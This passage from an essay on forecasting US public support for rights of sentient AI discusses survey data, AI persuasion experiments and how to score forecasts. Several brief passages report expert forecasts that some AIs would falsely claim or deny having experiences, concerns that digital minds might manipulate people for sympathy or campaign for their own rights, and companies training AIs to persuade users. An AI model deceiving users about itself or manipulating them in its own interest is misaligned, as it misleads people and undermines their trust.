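The answer may also depend on whether people assume the AI is sentient. The argument from cruelty has little force for someone who thinks a chatbot feels nothing. Researchers could test this by telling a third of participants to assume AIs have feelings, telling another third to assume they don't, and giving the rest no instruction. If supporters had an advantage only in the first group, a forecast would also need to predict how many people will come to believe that AIs have feelings.

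Even a large advantage wouldn't settle the matter, as the decline in support for immigrants' rights shows.

### A question about something hypothetical

All the rates in the table come from opinions about people or animals that already existed. For most respondents, a question about sentient AI is more like a thought experiment. Their answers may therefore stay the same for years and then change quickly once they have a particular system in mind.

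The answers could also stay the same but lose their practical meaning. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants pointed out that people could believe digital minds would deserve rights but want to avoid giving rights to the systems they use. The easiest way to reconcile these is to conclude that those systems aren't digital minds. Other participants expected the public to raise its standard for what counts as a mind as AI improves. In either case, support for the rights of "sentient AIs" could reach 60% without anyone granting rights to an actual AI.

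A forecaster therefore has to track opinion both on what sentient AIs would deserve and on whether any exist. Forecasters of opinion on same-sex marriage didn't have to track a question like the second, because both sides accepted that gay people existed.

People may also accept that digital minds exist but underestimate their total capacity for welfare. The experts expected the median citizen to underestimate it substantially. Their median answer was 2 on a scale where 1 means "strongly underestimates" and 4 means roughly accurate.

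### Systems that companies can redesign

AI companies have a lot of control over whether their systems claim to have feelings, whereas no company could decide how many gay people came out. Caviola and Saad's participants thought that some companies would train AIs not to make such claims, to avoid controversy and regulation, while others would meet customer demand for companions that seem conscious.

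The experts expected some AIs to misreport whether they have experiences. The median forecasts were that, ten years after the first digital mind, 14% of AIs built for conversation would consistently and falsely claim to have experiences, and 11.5% of digital minds would consistently and falsely deny having them.

Companies could also change what AIs want. Some participants thought certain digital minds might not care about politics or about being switched off. People might then support protecting them from harm but see no reason to give them civil rights. The experts' forecasts fit this, since they expected more support for basic protection than for civil rights.

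This makes opinion harder to extrapolate, because a few companies' decisions could within a year change what the public is judging. Forecasting how courts and party leaders would affect support for same-sex marriage was a similar problem, except that the companies' decisions also affect the AIs themselves.

### AI that talks to voters

Some of Caviola and Saad's participants thought that digital minds could campaign for their own rights and make them a major political issue, and some worried that digital minds would manipulate people to gain sympathy.

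AI is already very persuasive when people agree to a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across nearly 20,000 text conversations, AI moved people's views about 5 points further than the human experts did, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

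Persuasion works much less well when people haven't chosen to have the argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

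The 21 points are probably an upper limit, because some of the effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If 40% of a 21-point shift lasted, about 8 points would remain. If a tenth of adults had such a conversation about AI rights, national support would rise by 0.8 points, as much as replacement would add in four years with a 10-point age gap. If every adult had one, support would rise from 38% to about 46%.

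Most people won't seek out a debate about AI rights, though. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli similarly argues that the large effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world. The preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will reinforce people's existing habits more than it changes their views.

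These are good reasons to doubt that AI will quickly persuade the public to support its rights. But an economic policy may rarely come up in ordinary use, while someone who talks to an AI companion every day could easily ask how it feels. The companion's answer is also evidence of a sort, not just an argument. However, users might discount what an AI tells them because it has an obvious interest in its own rights. Companies could also train AIs to persuade users that they have no feelings, which would push opinion the other way.

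Using an AI companion may also make people more sympathetic to AI in general. Suppose it makes someone 18 points more likely to support AI rights, the same size as the effect Rosenfeld found for having a gay friend. If a third of new adults had used a companion and nobody in the oldest cohorts had, the new adults would be 6 points more supportive, and national support would rise by only about 0.1 points a year as they replaced the oldest cohorts. Companions could change national opinion much faster if older people used them too.

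The real effect could be larger or smaller than 18 points, and people who already sympathize with AI may be more likely to choose a companion. Pauketat's summary of the Sentience Institute's work in 2025 describes a survey and interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion app. The two groups had different attitudes toward AI. A better test would follow the same people from before they start using a companion, to see whether their views change.

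### How to write a scorable forecast

The table shows a forecast that could turn out to be clearly wrong, unlike "people will come to accept AI rights". It uses the 43% from averaging reference classes, and the numbers are again only an illustration.

| Part of the forecast | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Agreement with "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs" |
| Answers counted | "Somewhat agree" or stronger, leaving out "no opinion" |
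| Sample | US adults in the nationally representative AIMS sample, weighted to match the census |
| Date | The first wave in 2033, and void if AIMS doesn't ask the question that year |
| Condition | Fewer than 30% say that some existing AI is sentient |
| Forecast | 43%, with an 80% chance of a result between 25% and 55% |
| Comparison | No change from 38% |

The details can change the result by more than a decade of opinion change might. For example, leaving out people with no opinion raises support for legal rights in 2021 from about 32% to 37%, according to figures in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022). The choice of sample can matter even more. In late 2024, 66% of the national sample supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 57% of the Prolific sample.

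Forecasters also need to check the starting level. In March 2022, before the results of the 2021 survey came out, Pauketat and her colleagues asked people on Metaculus to predict five of them:

| AIMS question, 2021 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI could ever be sentient | 39% | 35% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 24% | 58% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AIs | 15% | 37% |
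| AI welfare is one of today's most important social issues | 4% | 30% |
| AIs may harm future generations | 66% | 69% |

The mean squared deviation is about 470, or a typical miss of 22 points. Forecasting no change in 63 American moral opinions over eight years gave a mean squared error of 44.9, or a typical miss of about 7 points. Guessing the current level of opinion on AI can therefore produce a much larger error than knowing that level and assuming it will stay the same for eight years.

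The condition should be checkable, so the example uses the share of people who believe that a digital mind exists rather than whether one exists. The 30% is arbitrary, and a forecaster could publish a second forecast that applies if the share is higher. A forecast meant to hold whatever happens needs no condition.

A forecaster could base the range on past changes. On 27 of the 33 issues that Strimling and colleagues studied, opinion moved by 0.34 or less in log-odds per decade. A change of that size would move 38% to 30% or 46%. That range is too narrow for AI rights, because worldwide averages smooth out the larger swings within individual countries and the reasons for distrusting past rates all add uncertainty. People also tend to make their ranges too narrow. The Sentience Institute's researchers gave 80% ranges for 77 results of their own survey shortly before running it, and only 53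 (69%) fell inside.

But a wide range shouldn't get full credit just for containing the answer. The interval score is a standard way to prevent this. For an 80% range, it equals the width of the range plus ten points for every point by which the result falls outside it, so lower scores are better. The example range, 25% to 55%, is 30 points wide. A no-change forecast that allows only for polling error would run from about 35% to 41%, a width of 6 points.

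| Result in 2033 | Score of the example forecast | Score of the no-change forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 39% | 30 | 6 |
| 50% | 30 | 96 |
| 60% | 80 | 196 |

The no-change forecast scores better if the result is between about 33% and 43%, and the wider forecast scores better otherwise. A forecaster who expects little change in opinion should therefore publish a narrower range.
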